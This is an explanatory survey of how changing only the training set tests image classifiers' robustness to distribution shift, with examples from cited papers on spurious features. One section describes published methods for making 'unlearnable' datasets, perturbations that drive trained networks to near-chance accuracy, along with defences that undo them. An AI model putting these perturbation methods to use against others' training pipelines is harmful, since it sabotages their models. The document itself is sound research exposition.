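# Testing robustness to distribution shift by changing only the training set

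## What does it mean to change only the training set?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as the names of animals to photographs. It learns from a *training set*, a collection of examples with their correct labels. Its developers then score it on a *test set* of labelled examples it was not trained on, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Developers usually draw both sets from the same source. If the two sets have different statistical properties, there is a *distribution shift*, and a classifier that is accurate on data like its training set may do much worse on the test set.

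Researchers can test how well a training method handles such shifts by creating a shift themselves. In a *training-only design*, they change only the training set, for example by adding a misleading cue to some of the images. They then train a new model on each version of the set and score all the models on the same test set.

Photographs of cows show why misleading cues matter. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, 2018) gives a recognition system's output for three of them. The system returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an alpine pasture. For one photograph of a cow by the sea it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another its closest label was "mammal". The shape of the cow is a *core feature* because it predicts the label in both the training data and the test data. Grass is a *spurious feature* if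 it predicts the label in the training data, where most cows stand on pasture, but not in the test data. Whether grass is spurious therefore depends on both sets. If all the test photographs were taken on farms, grass would still predict the label. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) likewise defines a spurious correlation as one that holds in the training distribution but not in the test distribution.

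Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training set, whether the model recognises a cow by the animal itself or by the grass under it. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a trained model tends to rely on a spurious feature when that feature correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn.

### Models and learning methods

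A *model* is the fixed rule, produced by training, that maps inputs to labels. A *learning method* is the procedure that turns a training set into a model. It includes the architecture (the layout of the network), the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's numbers), all the settings, and the rule for when to stop. The same method produces a different model when the training photographs change, and usually also when only the random seed changes.

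If a model fails to recognize cows on beaches, the cause may be the training photographs, the method or an unlucky run. Studying that model alone cannot show which. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, examined five tests for deciding whether one learning algorithm outperforms another on a given task. For algorithms that can be run ten times, he recommended a test that retrains them on different portions of the data, partly because it "directly measures variation due to the choice of training set". A more recent framework, *ModelDiff* (2022), compares two learning algorithms by how the models they produce rely on their training data.

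### Three designs

Accuracies can be arranged in a grid with one row for each version of the training set and one column for each version of the test set. A training-only design fills in a single column, while a test-only design fills in a single row. A two-sided design, which changes both sets, fills in either the whole grid or only the cells where training and test data match.

| Design | Training data | Test data | What it measures | Models to train |
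|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-only | fixed | varied | how a finished model responds to changed inputs | none, if a model exists |
| Training-only | varied | fixed | how a learning method responds to changed training data | at least one per condition |
| Two-sided | varied | varied | how well a method learns a changed task, or how the two changes interact | at least one per training set |

Most well-known robustness benchmarks change only the test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 existing classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 213 test conditions. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that differed, in fine steps, more and more from the objects' usual surroundings. Accuracy fell in all 35 models, by about 9 to 19 percentage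 points between the most similar and most dissimilar pairs. Such an experiment needs no access to the training data and can be run on a single model. It shows that the model depends on background, but not whether training the same method on different data would have removed that dependence.

Training-only experiments address that question, but they require training many models. Wiles and colleagues used images whose attributes, such as shape and colour, they could control. They made every combination of attributes equally common in the test data. For the training data, they took images in which the label and another attribute went together, then added N images in which the two were unrelated. The smaller N, the stronger the spurious correlation. They tested 19 methods on several kinds of shift, with five seeds for each setting, and trained more than 85,000 models. Jeon, Choi and colleagues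 (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, extended the approach to several simultaneous shifts and 26 algorithms, and analysed over 100,000 models. Every condition needs a new model, so the accuracies describe the training method rather than any single model.

When both sets change, what the results show depends on which pairs of training and test sets the experimenter uses. Matching pairs contain no shift, so accuracy on them measures how much a method can learn from the altered data. Testing every pair can show whether a change in training helps on some test sets and hurts on others. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) takes this approach, using coloured squares whose link to the label varies across training sets, and several purpose-built test sets. If an experimenter compares only two pairs that differ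 in both training set and test set, the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to either change alone.

*Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of image backgrounds by Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, uses all three designs. When only the test set changed, models trained on ordinary images lost 13 to 22 percentage points of accuracy when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds typical of the class. When both sets changed, models trained and tested on backgrounds alone reached around 40 to 50 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing, so backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the label. When only the training set changed, a model trained on images with random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher than one trained on the original images, with both tested on images with random backgrounds.

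### Notation and the accuracy drop

Let A stand for a learning method and T for a fixed test set. D_0 is the unmodified training set, and D_k is the same training set after the experimenter has added k distinct spurious features to it. Then acc(A, D_k, T) is the accuracy on T of the model that A produces from D_k, averaged over runs if there are several. The *accuracy drop* is

acc(A, D_0, T) − acc(A, D_k, T).

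A positive value means that accuracy on T was lower after training on the modified data. The following invented numbers are for two methods, A and B, with five added features and a test set of 1,000 images.

| Method (invented numbers) | Accuracy after training on D_0 | Accuracy after training on D_5 | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 80% | 14 points |
| B | 86% | 78% | 8 points |

Method A has the higher final accuracy, 80 percent to 78, so it is the better choice for someone who must train on contaminated data and wants as few errors as possible. Method B has the smaller drop, which measures how far the added features disturbed learning. The drop is a poor goal by itself, because a method that ignores the image and always answers "cow" has a drop of exactly zero. Any report of results should include both accuracies along with the drop.

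The same conflict arises in test-only work. Taori and colleagues compare a hypothetical model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent under a shift with another that falls from 90 to 76. They call the first more robust, although its final accuracy is lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found a real case in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, where they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five severities each. Their main score measures errors on corrupted images relative to those of an older network, AlexNet, and it improved from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for the newer ResNet-50. The newer networks made fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images, but the *increase* in errors from clean to corrupted images changed negligibly from AlexNet to the ResNets.

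Taori and colleagues correct for a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set with a quantity they call effective robustness. They fit a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted test set (acc₂) from its accuracy on the ordinary one (acc₁). Effective robustness is acc₂ − β(acc₁), the amount by which a model's accuracy on the shifted test set exceeds the prediction. They also ask that an intervention raise acc₂, since a change can improve effective robustness while lowering both accuracies. The correction is harder when the models have different training data, because no single test set is then the ordinary one for all of them. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore uses several ordinary test sets.

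Both kinds of drop are calculated by subtraction, but a test-only design compares one model's performance on two test sets, while a training-only design compares two models' performance on the same test set.

### What a fixed test set secures

The difference matters because test sets are not equally hard, even when their makers try to match them. Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure. Most ImageNet models score about 12 points lower on the new set, although people do about equally well on both, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues. An experimenter who collected a new test set for each training condition could mistake such a gap for an effect of the training data. If the test set T is fixed, whatever makes its images hard is present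 in every condition.

A fixed test set also ensures that neither model is scored on easier images by chance. If the experimenter had scored the two models of the invented method A on separate random samples of 1,000 images, the choice of images alone would have given the difference between their accuracies a standard error of about 1.5 points. T is still a sample, so the drop on T only estimates the drop on other images of the same kind.

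The terms acc(A, D_0, T) and acc(A, D_k, T) use the same method and test examples, so they can differ only because of the training data or training noise, the variation between runs of the same method.

### One test set is one destination

Raising k changes the training data but not the test data, so the result holds for one test distribution and can reverse on another. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao and colleagues found that the model trained on random backgrounds was more accurate than its counterpart on images with random backgrounds but less accurate on the original images. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in models that learn which of two items is preferable. Adding tied pairs to the training data raised accuracy from 71.0 to 81.1 percent on test data in which the spurious features carried no information, but lowered it from 86.0 to 84.2 percent on test data in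 which those features still predicted the preferred item.

Both cases involve different kinds of test data, but a change of degree within one kind can be enough to alter how methods compare. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) showed this with handwritten digits in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*. They trained small networks on clean and faintly noisy images, using more than 20 methods, and tested them at ten levels of noise. For each method, they then looked at how the three models that did best at level 4 performed at other levels. At level 4, CAD averaged 94.1 percent and Mixup 93.2, a difference within the spread between models. At level 5, CAD averaged 78.7 percent and Mixup 84.1, and at level 6 they averaged 58.6 and 69.2. Testing only at level 4 would have suggested that the two methods were equal, or that CAD was slightly better, and would have missed Mixup's lead of more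 than ten points at level 6. The choice of digits cannot explain this gap, since the paper's appendix states that every test set came from the same original images.

Li and colleagues also varied the training data, which brings their work close to a training-only design. Models trained on images with strong noise were generally robust to milder noise too. But adding strongly rotated digits to the training set could lower accuracy on slightly rotated ones. A single test set of strongly rotated digits would have shown the benefit of this training but not the drop in accuracy.

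Noise and rotation are easy to grade but rather artificial. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, produced graded shifts in realistic pictures with an image generator, a model that turns a list of random numbers into an image. They drew the numbers for the training images from one region and the numbers for the test images from another, and slid or stretched the test region in steps. They define the intensity of the shift as

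1 − (size of the overlap between the two regions) / (size of the test region).

The measure of shift is 0 when the training region covers the whole test region, and approaches 1 as the overlap disappears. The images changed little to the eye, yet all the classifiers lost accuracy. The accuracy loss grew roughly linearly with the average distance from a test image to its nearest training image, at a rate that differed between models. Doubling the number of training images from the same region hardly changed robustness, but training on images from the generator's whole range eliminated the drop in accuracy.

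One test set is not enough to compare two methods, even if their accuracy falls in a straight line with distance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one method scores 94 − 7d percent at distance d and another scores 88 − 4d. The first method leads by 87 to 84 at a distance of 1 but trails by 73 to 76 at a distance of 3. The decline is also not always a straight line. In the digit experiment, CAD lost 15.4 points over one step of noise and 20.1 over the next.

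A training-only experiment can cover more test distributions with little extra compute, because almost all of the compute goes into training. Once the models for D_0 and every D_k are trained, the experimenter can score them on several test sets, such as a clean one and one in which the added features point to wrong labels. Each test set must stay the same for all training conditions, and its results must be reported separately, because an average over several degrees of shift can hide the crossings that Li and colleagues found.

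## What happens when training images carry a mark that gives away the label?

A spurious feature can be as small as a single pixel. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduces two altered versions of MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In *binary shiftMNIST*, each training image has an extra pixel at its left border, and the pixel's position reveals the digit. The test images lack this pixel. In *textured shiftMNIST*, the training images of each digit share a type of background texture that no other digit has, while the test images combine digits and textures at random.

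They trained a ResNet and a reversible network on both versions. A ResNet is a common design for image classifiers. A reversible network turns an image into a list of numbers from which the image can be recomputed exactly. They trained both networks with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and also trained the reversible network with a new loss that the paper proposes.

| Version | Network and loss | Training error | Test error |
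|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | ResNet, standard loss | 0.00% | 73.80% |
| Binary | Reversible network, standard loss | 0.00% | 57.09% |
| Binary | Reversible network, new loss | 0.02% | 34.73% |
| Textured | ResNet, standard loss | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Textured | Reversible network, standard loss | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Textured | Reversible network, new loss | 0.53% | 59.99% |

Guessing among ten digits gives an error of about 90 percent, so the ResNet did little better than guessing on the textured test images. The table has one number for each network and no measure of how much results would vary between runs.

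The reversible network had a test error of 0.39 percent after standard training on ordinary MNIST, so its accuracy drop in the binary version is 56.7 points. With the new loss, the drop is about 34 points. The textured version has no such baseline. A network trained only on plain backgrounds might misclassify digits on textures because the textures are unfamiliar. A network trained on randomly paired digits and textures would be a better comparison.

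The new loss is meant to make a network use the shape of the digit even when the pixel alone gives away every training label. The reversible network's classifier uses only ten of the output numbers, one per digit. With the standard loss on ordinary MNIST, a second classifier could identify the digit from the remaining numbers with an error of only 0.34 percent, which shows how much information the first classifier left unused. The new loss trains such a second classifier alongside the network and adjusts the network to make that classifier fail, which pushes information about the label into the ten numbers the first classifier uses. After this training, the second classifier's error on ordinary MNIST was 27.70 percent.

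On shiftMNIST, the new loss lowered the reversible network's test error by 22.4 points in the binary version and 13.7 in the textured one. The paper's text reports larger improvements of almost 38 and around 28 points, but these are roughly the differences from the ResNet's test error, so they reflect a change of architecture as well as a change of loss.

### One pixel against more uniform digits

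Wolff and Wolff (2022) repeated the binary experiment in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. The original table lists an error of 73.80 percent for the ResNet in the binary version, or 26.2 percent accuracy, but Wolff and Wolff describe the original result as a fall in accuracy from 100 to 13 percent. The 13 percent figure fits the textured version, where the ResNet's accuracy was 12.2 percent. The confusion probably comes from a passage where Jacobsen and colleagues give error rates of "up to 87%" for both versions together and then mention the single missing pixel as an example. An accuracy of 26 percent is well above guessing, so the ResNet in the binary version still recognised some digits by their shape.

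The new measurements by Wolff and Wolff do not depend on that figure. They asked whether a network would rely less on the label-revealing pixel if the digits varied less. For each digit, they selected the training images closest to the class average, as measured inside a network that already classified MNIST. The selections ranged from the closest 1 percent to the whole training set. They added the pixel to every image, trained a small ResNet five times on each selection, and scored it on three fixed test sets: digits alone, the pixel alone, and both together.

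With the full variety of training digits, the network could classify images from the pixel alone but not from the digit alone. As the training digits became more uniform, accuracy rose on digits alone and fell on the pixel alone. With the 5 percent selection, the network classified ordinary test digits fairly well. With selections in the middle, it was accurate only when the digit and the pixel were both present. Accuracy on the test set with both features stayed high throughout, so that test set could not have revealed these differences.

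Narrowing the selection also left fewer distinct digits to learn from. That would normally lower accuracy on ordinary test digits, so it does not explain the rise.

The result also qualifies another finding in the paper. With artificial images of shapes, colours and textures, Wolff and Wolff found that networks relied more on features that covered more pixels. A digit covers far more pixels than the mark at the border, yet the networks relied more on the mark, even when the training digits included the full range of handwriting. The mark looks the same in every image of a class, and this consistency evidently mattered more than its small size.

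### Easy and hard features in paired images

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) instead varied the difficulty of the added feature. They used "dominoes", images made by placing a picture containing the added feature above one containing the core feature. In one set, every coat has a handwritten 0 above it and every dress a 1, or the reverse, so either half is enough to identify the class. The test images keep the bottom half and have a blank top half.

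They measured difficulty by *prediction depth*. At each layer of the network, a simple classifier labels an image by comparing it with the training images whose internal representations are most similar. The prediction depth is the layer after which that label no longer changes. A low average depth means that a dataset is easy for the network.

The table shows accuracies over four runs of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer neural network, with the average depth of each half in brackets. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, KMNIST Japanese characters, and CIFAR-10 small colour photographs. Each task uses two classes from each collection.

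| Added feature (top) | Core feature (bottom) | Accuracy with both halves | Accuracy with blank top |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5) | 98.91% | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5) | 99.97% | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5 ± 0.66% |
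| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

The added features all predict the training label perfectly, so predictive power cannot explain the differences in core-only accuracy, which is measured on images with a blank top half. This accuracy stayed above 98 percent when the added feature was harder than the core feature. It fell to about 50 percent, which is chance for two classes, when the added feature was handwritten digits above clothes or Japanese characters. The blank top half alone cannot explain the drop, since networks trained with photographs on top still classified these images accurately.

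The exception is the last row, where the added feature was easier but core-only accuracy averaged 69 percent, with a very large spread. Murali and colleagues found that the network used different halves of the image depending on the random seed. A single run could therefore have suggested almost any degree of dependence. They attribute this variation to the small gap in difficulty, 1.1 layers. The result was much more stable for MNIST above Fashion-MNIST, where the gap was 1.7 layers.

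The same paper includes a comparison on all ten KMNIST classes in which only the training images differ. In the altered set, each class's images had a white patch in a position specific to that class. A network trained on these images scored about 8 percent on the original test images, while one trained on the original training images scored about 98 percent.

Whether a patch is easy to learn depends on the network's architecture. In an example from Murali and colleagues, the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and a white patch sits in the bottom left corner of even digits and the bottom right corner of odd ones. A Deep Sets network processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position, so it cannot use the patch's position to predict the label. An ordinary fully connected network takes position into account and can learn the patch instead of the digit.

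### Datasets designed to be unlearnable

Some researchers plant misleading features in photographs so that people can publish them without others being able to train useful models on them. An *unlearnable* dataset contains the original images with the correct labels, but with a small change, or *perturbation*, to each image. Many methods change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. The researchers count a method as successful if models trained on the perturbed images have low accuracy on unperturbed test images. This is a training-only design in which the experimenter looks for the most damaging training set.

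Formally, let x_i be a training image, y_i its label and δ_i its perturbation. A network with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) learns by minimising

Σ_i loss(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i),

where f_θ(x) is the network's output for image x. The maker of the dataset chooses the perturbations so that the resulting network has the highest possible loss on clean test images. Solving this exactly is impractical for large networks, because every candidate set of perturbations would require new training.

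Practical methods therefore use substitutes, which can look like opposites. *Error-minimising noise* makes the training images so easy to classify that a network has little left to learn from them. Another method uses *adversarial examples*, images changed to make an already trained network misclassify them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared both on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.69 percent to 19.93 percent with error-minimising noise and to 6.25 percent with adversarial examples.

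Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, applied the idea of binary shiftMNIST to photographs. They changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 image, using the same position and value for every image in a class. For each class, they searched for a position and value that would change the original pixel strongly and consistently across images. Training on these images reduced a network's accuracy almost to that of an untrained one.

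### Linear separability

Yu and colleagues looked for a property the different perturbations share. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and chooses the class with the highest sum. Data are *linearly separable* if some linear classifier can label every item correctly. They gave each perturbation the label of its image and fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. It labelled 100 percent correctly for four of the five sets and 91.5 percent for the fifth, compared with 49.9 percent for the original CIFAR-10 images.

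The researchers also built separable perturbations from scratch, because a property that harmful perturbations share may not be what causes the harm. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around it. They then turned each coordinate of a point into a small square patch of uniform value, scaled the pattern down and added it to an image of that class. Generating the patterns took seconds and required no knowledge of the images. On CIFAR-10, training on the altered images lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.69 to 13.54 percent. Accuracy fell from 95.0 to 10.6 percent for a DenseNet-121 and from 91.3 to 28.3 percent for a VGG-11, an older design.

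Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient, but the perturbation must also remain easy to learn after the training method alters the images. In one of their tests, they generated a separate value for every pixel instead of using patches, and accuracy on clean images stayed high, evidently because random cropping and flipping during training disrupted the finer patterns.

Later work showed that linear separability is not necessary either. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, examined *autoregressive* perturbations, in which a rule generates pixel values from neighbouring ones. A linear classifier could fit only 39.58 percent of these, compared with 53.88 percent of the original images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached only 13.77 percent accuracy on clean ones. A small two-layer convolutional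 network can separate these perturbations, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity is a better description than linear separability. Simplicity is less precise, but it agrees with the dominoes experiments, where difficulty for the particular network mattered.

Linear classifiers can be enough to construct a training set that greatly reduces a network's accuracy. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) first train a linear classifier on clean images. They then try to adjust each image's perturbation so that the classifier recognises the class from the perturbation alone but cannot tell it from the image minus the perturbation. They use these differences as the training images, so a network can learn the label from the negative of the perturbation. The procedure took about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about 15 hours for one method that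 uses deep networks. Training on the altered images reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 92.11 to 12.77 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 72.70 to 2.11 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

To check whether networks had learned the perturbations, Liu and colleagues added perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images and counted how often the network predicted the perturbation's label. It did so for 96.36 percent of images with their own method and 99.52 percent with autoregressive perturbations, but only 17.97 percent with a variant of error-minimising noise. The network trained with that variant also did badly on clean images, so low clean accuracy is not enough to show that a network follows the perturbation wherever it appears.

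Liu and colleagues also propose a general explanation, that unlearnable data make deep networks behave more like linear classifiers. Their evidence is indirect. Perturbing half of the training set with any of the eight methods they tried made networks lose more accuracy under a simple attack that exploits locally linear behaviour. But the additional loss ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points, and networks can be vulnerable to such attacks for other reasons.

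### Marking only part of the training set

These large drops in accuracy occur when every training image is perturbed. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained on just the clean 40 percent of the images reached 88.56 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, and that adding perturbed images to make up the other 60 percent changed this little. Accuracy fell steeply only when the perturbed share exceeded 80 percent, because too few clean images remained.

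They explain this with gradients, which give the direction in which a change to the network's parameters raises the loss fastest. Let g_c be the average gradient on clean images, g_u the average gradient on perturbed ones, α the perturbed share and η the learning rate, the size of each training step. One small step changes the loss on clean images by approximately

−η g_c · [α g_u + (1 − α) g_c].

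If the two gradients are at right angles, g_c · g_u is zero and the change is −η(1 − α)|g_c|². The perturbed images then slow learning from the clean ones without undoing it. The paper assumes the right angle and supports the assumption with measurements.

It also matters how the clean images are distributed across classes. Yu and colleagues perturbed every training image in three of CIFAR-10's ten classes and none in the other seven. Accuracy on clean test images was 0.6 percent for the three classes and 94.0 percent for the others. This is probably because the network had never seen an unperturbed image from those three classes, so it could treat the absence of a perturbation as evidence against them. Marking 30 percent of a training set can therefore have almost no effect or cause near-total failure on some classes, depending on which images carry the mark.

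### The same marks under different learning methods

A dataset that yields low accuracy after ordinary training may still be learnable by another method. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared ordinary training with two alternatives. *Adversarial training* changes the training images slightly at each step to make the network err, and trains it to label them correctly. Their own method, *orthogonal projection*, first fits a linear classifier to the perturbed images. It then removes the patterns that this classifier uses from every image and trains a network on what remains. An image x becomes (I − QQᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the classifier's weights.

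The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Perturbation in the training set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| One pixel per image | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| Separable patches of Yu and colleagues | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |

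Both alternatives lower accuracy somewhat on unmodified data, and both recover most of it with the separable patches. Which method does better depends on which of the other two perturbations is used. Projection leads by 76 points with the single pixel, which a linear classifier can find. Adversarial training prepares a network only for small changes to each pixel, and it fails in this case. It leads by 71 points with the autoregressive perturbations, which a linear classifier cannot isolate. An experiment with only one of these two perturbations would have ranked one method far above the other.

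Routine image preparation can decide the result. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained on images with error-minimising noise reached 24.82 percent accuracy with ordinary cropping and flipping, but 89.15 percent when they also converted the training images to greyscale. The same step raised accuracy only from 12.87 to 17.01 percent with the perturbations they built from linear classifiers.

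## What causes the fall in accuracy on a clean test set?

A network trained on marked images can lose accuracy on a clean test set for several reasons. The most obvious is that it has learned the marks and ignores the objects. It may also have learned the core feature poorly, or too slowly to finish within the training budget. The marks may have covered useful parts of the images or changed their overall brightness or texture. If every training image had a mark, the network has also never seen an image without one. Several of these causes can act at once, and the size of the drop does not show which ones are responsible.

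### Which layers cause the extra errors

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, attribute shares of the extra errors to different parts of the network. In the simplest version, the parts are a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which computes the label from those numbers. Either part can be trained on clean data, where the spurious feature has no relation to the label, or on skewed data, where that feature predicts the label.

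Let E(c, s) be the error on a clean test set when the extractor learned from clean data and the last layer from skewed data. E(c, c), E(s, c) and E(s, s) have corresponding meanings, with the extractor always first. The extra error from training on skewed data is E(s, s) − E(c, c), and there are two ways to split it:

E(s, s) − E(c, c) = [E(s, s) − E(c, s)] + [E(c, s) − E(c, c)]

E(s, s) − E(c, c) = [E(s, s) − E(s, c)] + [E(s, c) − E(c, c)]

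| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| E(s, s) − E(c, s) | spurious feature encoding | extra error due to the skewed extractor, when the last layer learns from skewed data |
| E(c, s) − E(c, c) | core feature underutilisation | extra error due to the skewed last layer, when the extractor is clean |
| E(s, s) − E(s, c) | spurious feature amplification | extra error due to the skewed last layer, when the extractor is also skewed |
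| E(s, c) − E(c, c) | core feature forgetting | extra error due to the skewed extractor, when the last layer learns from clean data |

Retraining one part after the other has finished would change the amount and timing of its training as well as the data. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train two networks in parallel. To find E(c, s), they proceed as follows:

1. Start both networks from the same weights.
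2. Draw a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of the same batch.
3. Update the first network on the clean batch and the second on the skewed batch.
4. Copy the first network's extractor into the second network, and return to step 2.

In the second network, the extractor learns only from clean images and the last layer only from skewed ones. Swapping the two kinds of data gives E(s, c). The procedure works for any group of layers, and Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks.

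They used three kinds of skew. On CIFAR-10, they blended a handwritten digit into the upper left corner of each photograph as a watermark, and in the skewed set the digit matched the class. In Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the background matched the type of bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, gender matched the label. They trained three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) and a vision transformer (DeiT-Ti), and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the average error on the clean test set for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on either clean data or data in which 127 of every 128 images came from the fully skewed set.

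| Network | CIFAR-10, strong watermark | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% → 17.5% | 2.0% → 19.9% | 5.8% → 20.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 2.1% → 18.2% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% → 52.4% | 2.5% → 25.3% | 6.0% → 21.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% → 11.6% | 0.8% → 10.9% | 5.8% → 20.8% |

The clean CIFAR-10 images also had watermarks, but with random digits, and the clean Waterbirds images had random backgrounds. The extra errors on these two datasets therefore cannot come from a covered corner or a missing watermark. The skewed ResNet-18 clearly relied on the watermarks, because its error rate was only 0.3 percent when they matched the class in the test images. A random digit corresponds to a wrong class about nine times out of ten, so this reliance probably caused more errors than it would have on photographs without watermarks.

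For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training the last layer on skewed images made almost no difference when the extractor had learned from clean ones. E(c, s) was about 4.3 percent, the same as E(c, c). An extractor trained with random watermarks gains little from representing them, so the last layer had nothing misleading to use. With a skewed extractor, the error was 25.3 percent if the last layer also learned from skewed images, but only about 9 percent if it learned from clean ones. Nearly all of the 21 extra points therefore count as encoding under the first split, while under the second about 16 count as amplification and 5 as forgetting.

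Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that early layers mostly encode the spurious feature, while later layers mostly forget core features. They extended the intervention one block at a time, starting from the input, and recorded how much each block added. "Early" is relative, because in the pretrained networks the first block contributed at most about 7 percent of the encoding, and the largest contribution came from a block in the middle or next to the end. The last layer contributed 67 to 88 percent of the forgetting.

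The word "forgetting" can mislead, because most of the information needed to recognise the object was still in the extractor's output. The last layer's contribution is the 67 to 88 percent of the extra error that disappears when that layer alone learns from clean data, so the layer had not been using this information properly. The remaining 12 to 33 percent reflects core features that the extractor had lost or never learned.

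The contributions of single blocks are not additive. In one CelebA experiment, the next-to-last block of VGG-11 was trained on clean data and all the others on skewed data. The error was 32.5 percent, compared with 21.3 percent when the whole network was trained on skewed data. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block was badly suited to representing the spurious feature, and that the other blocks compensated by mixing that feature with the core features.

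### Slower learning of the core feature

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) measured how long a network takes to learn the core feature, which errors at the end of training do not show. Its inputs were artificial strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label equals the core feature, which is the product of a fixed set of entries. The spurious feature is the product of a separate set. Products of more entries are harder to learn, so the researchers could set the difficulty of each feature. They could also set λ, the share of training examples in which the two features agree. At λ = 0.5, the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

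They trained small two-layer networks on a continuous supply of new examples and counted the epochs (rounds of training) until the networks' predictions reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the spurious correlation, λ, made little difference up to about 0.8, after which the delay grew quickly.

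Part of this delay follows from the loss. Suppose that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature and the rest has learned nothing yet. The best prediction from the spurious feature alone gives probability λ to the label it indicates. With cross-entropy loss, the influence of an example on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability of its correct label. The features agree in a share λ of the examples, each with influence 1 − λ. They disagree in a share 1 − λ, each with influence λ. The average is

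λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without a correlation the average would be 1/2, so the correlation multiplies the signal for learning the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and about 0.04 at λ = 0.99, and it approaches zero as the correlation becomes perfect. The correlation was perfect in the shiftMNIST training sets. The calculation applies only while the rest of the network is near its starting point.

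With unlimited data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99, but slower learning led to worse final performance when the training set was limited. The same spurious feature can therefore cause a temporary or a permanent drop in accuracy, depending on the amount of training data.

Other theoretical results are similar for the early stages of training but differ on the outcome. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, a network learns the spurious feature faster at first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses networks that learn exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In that model, the spurious feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it. Whether more training helps may therefore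 depend on the task.

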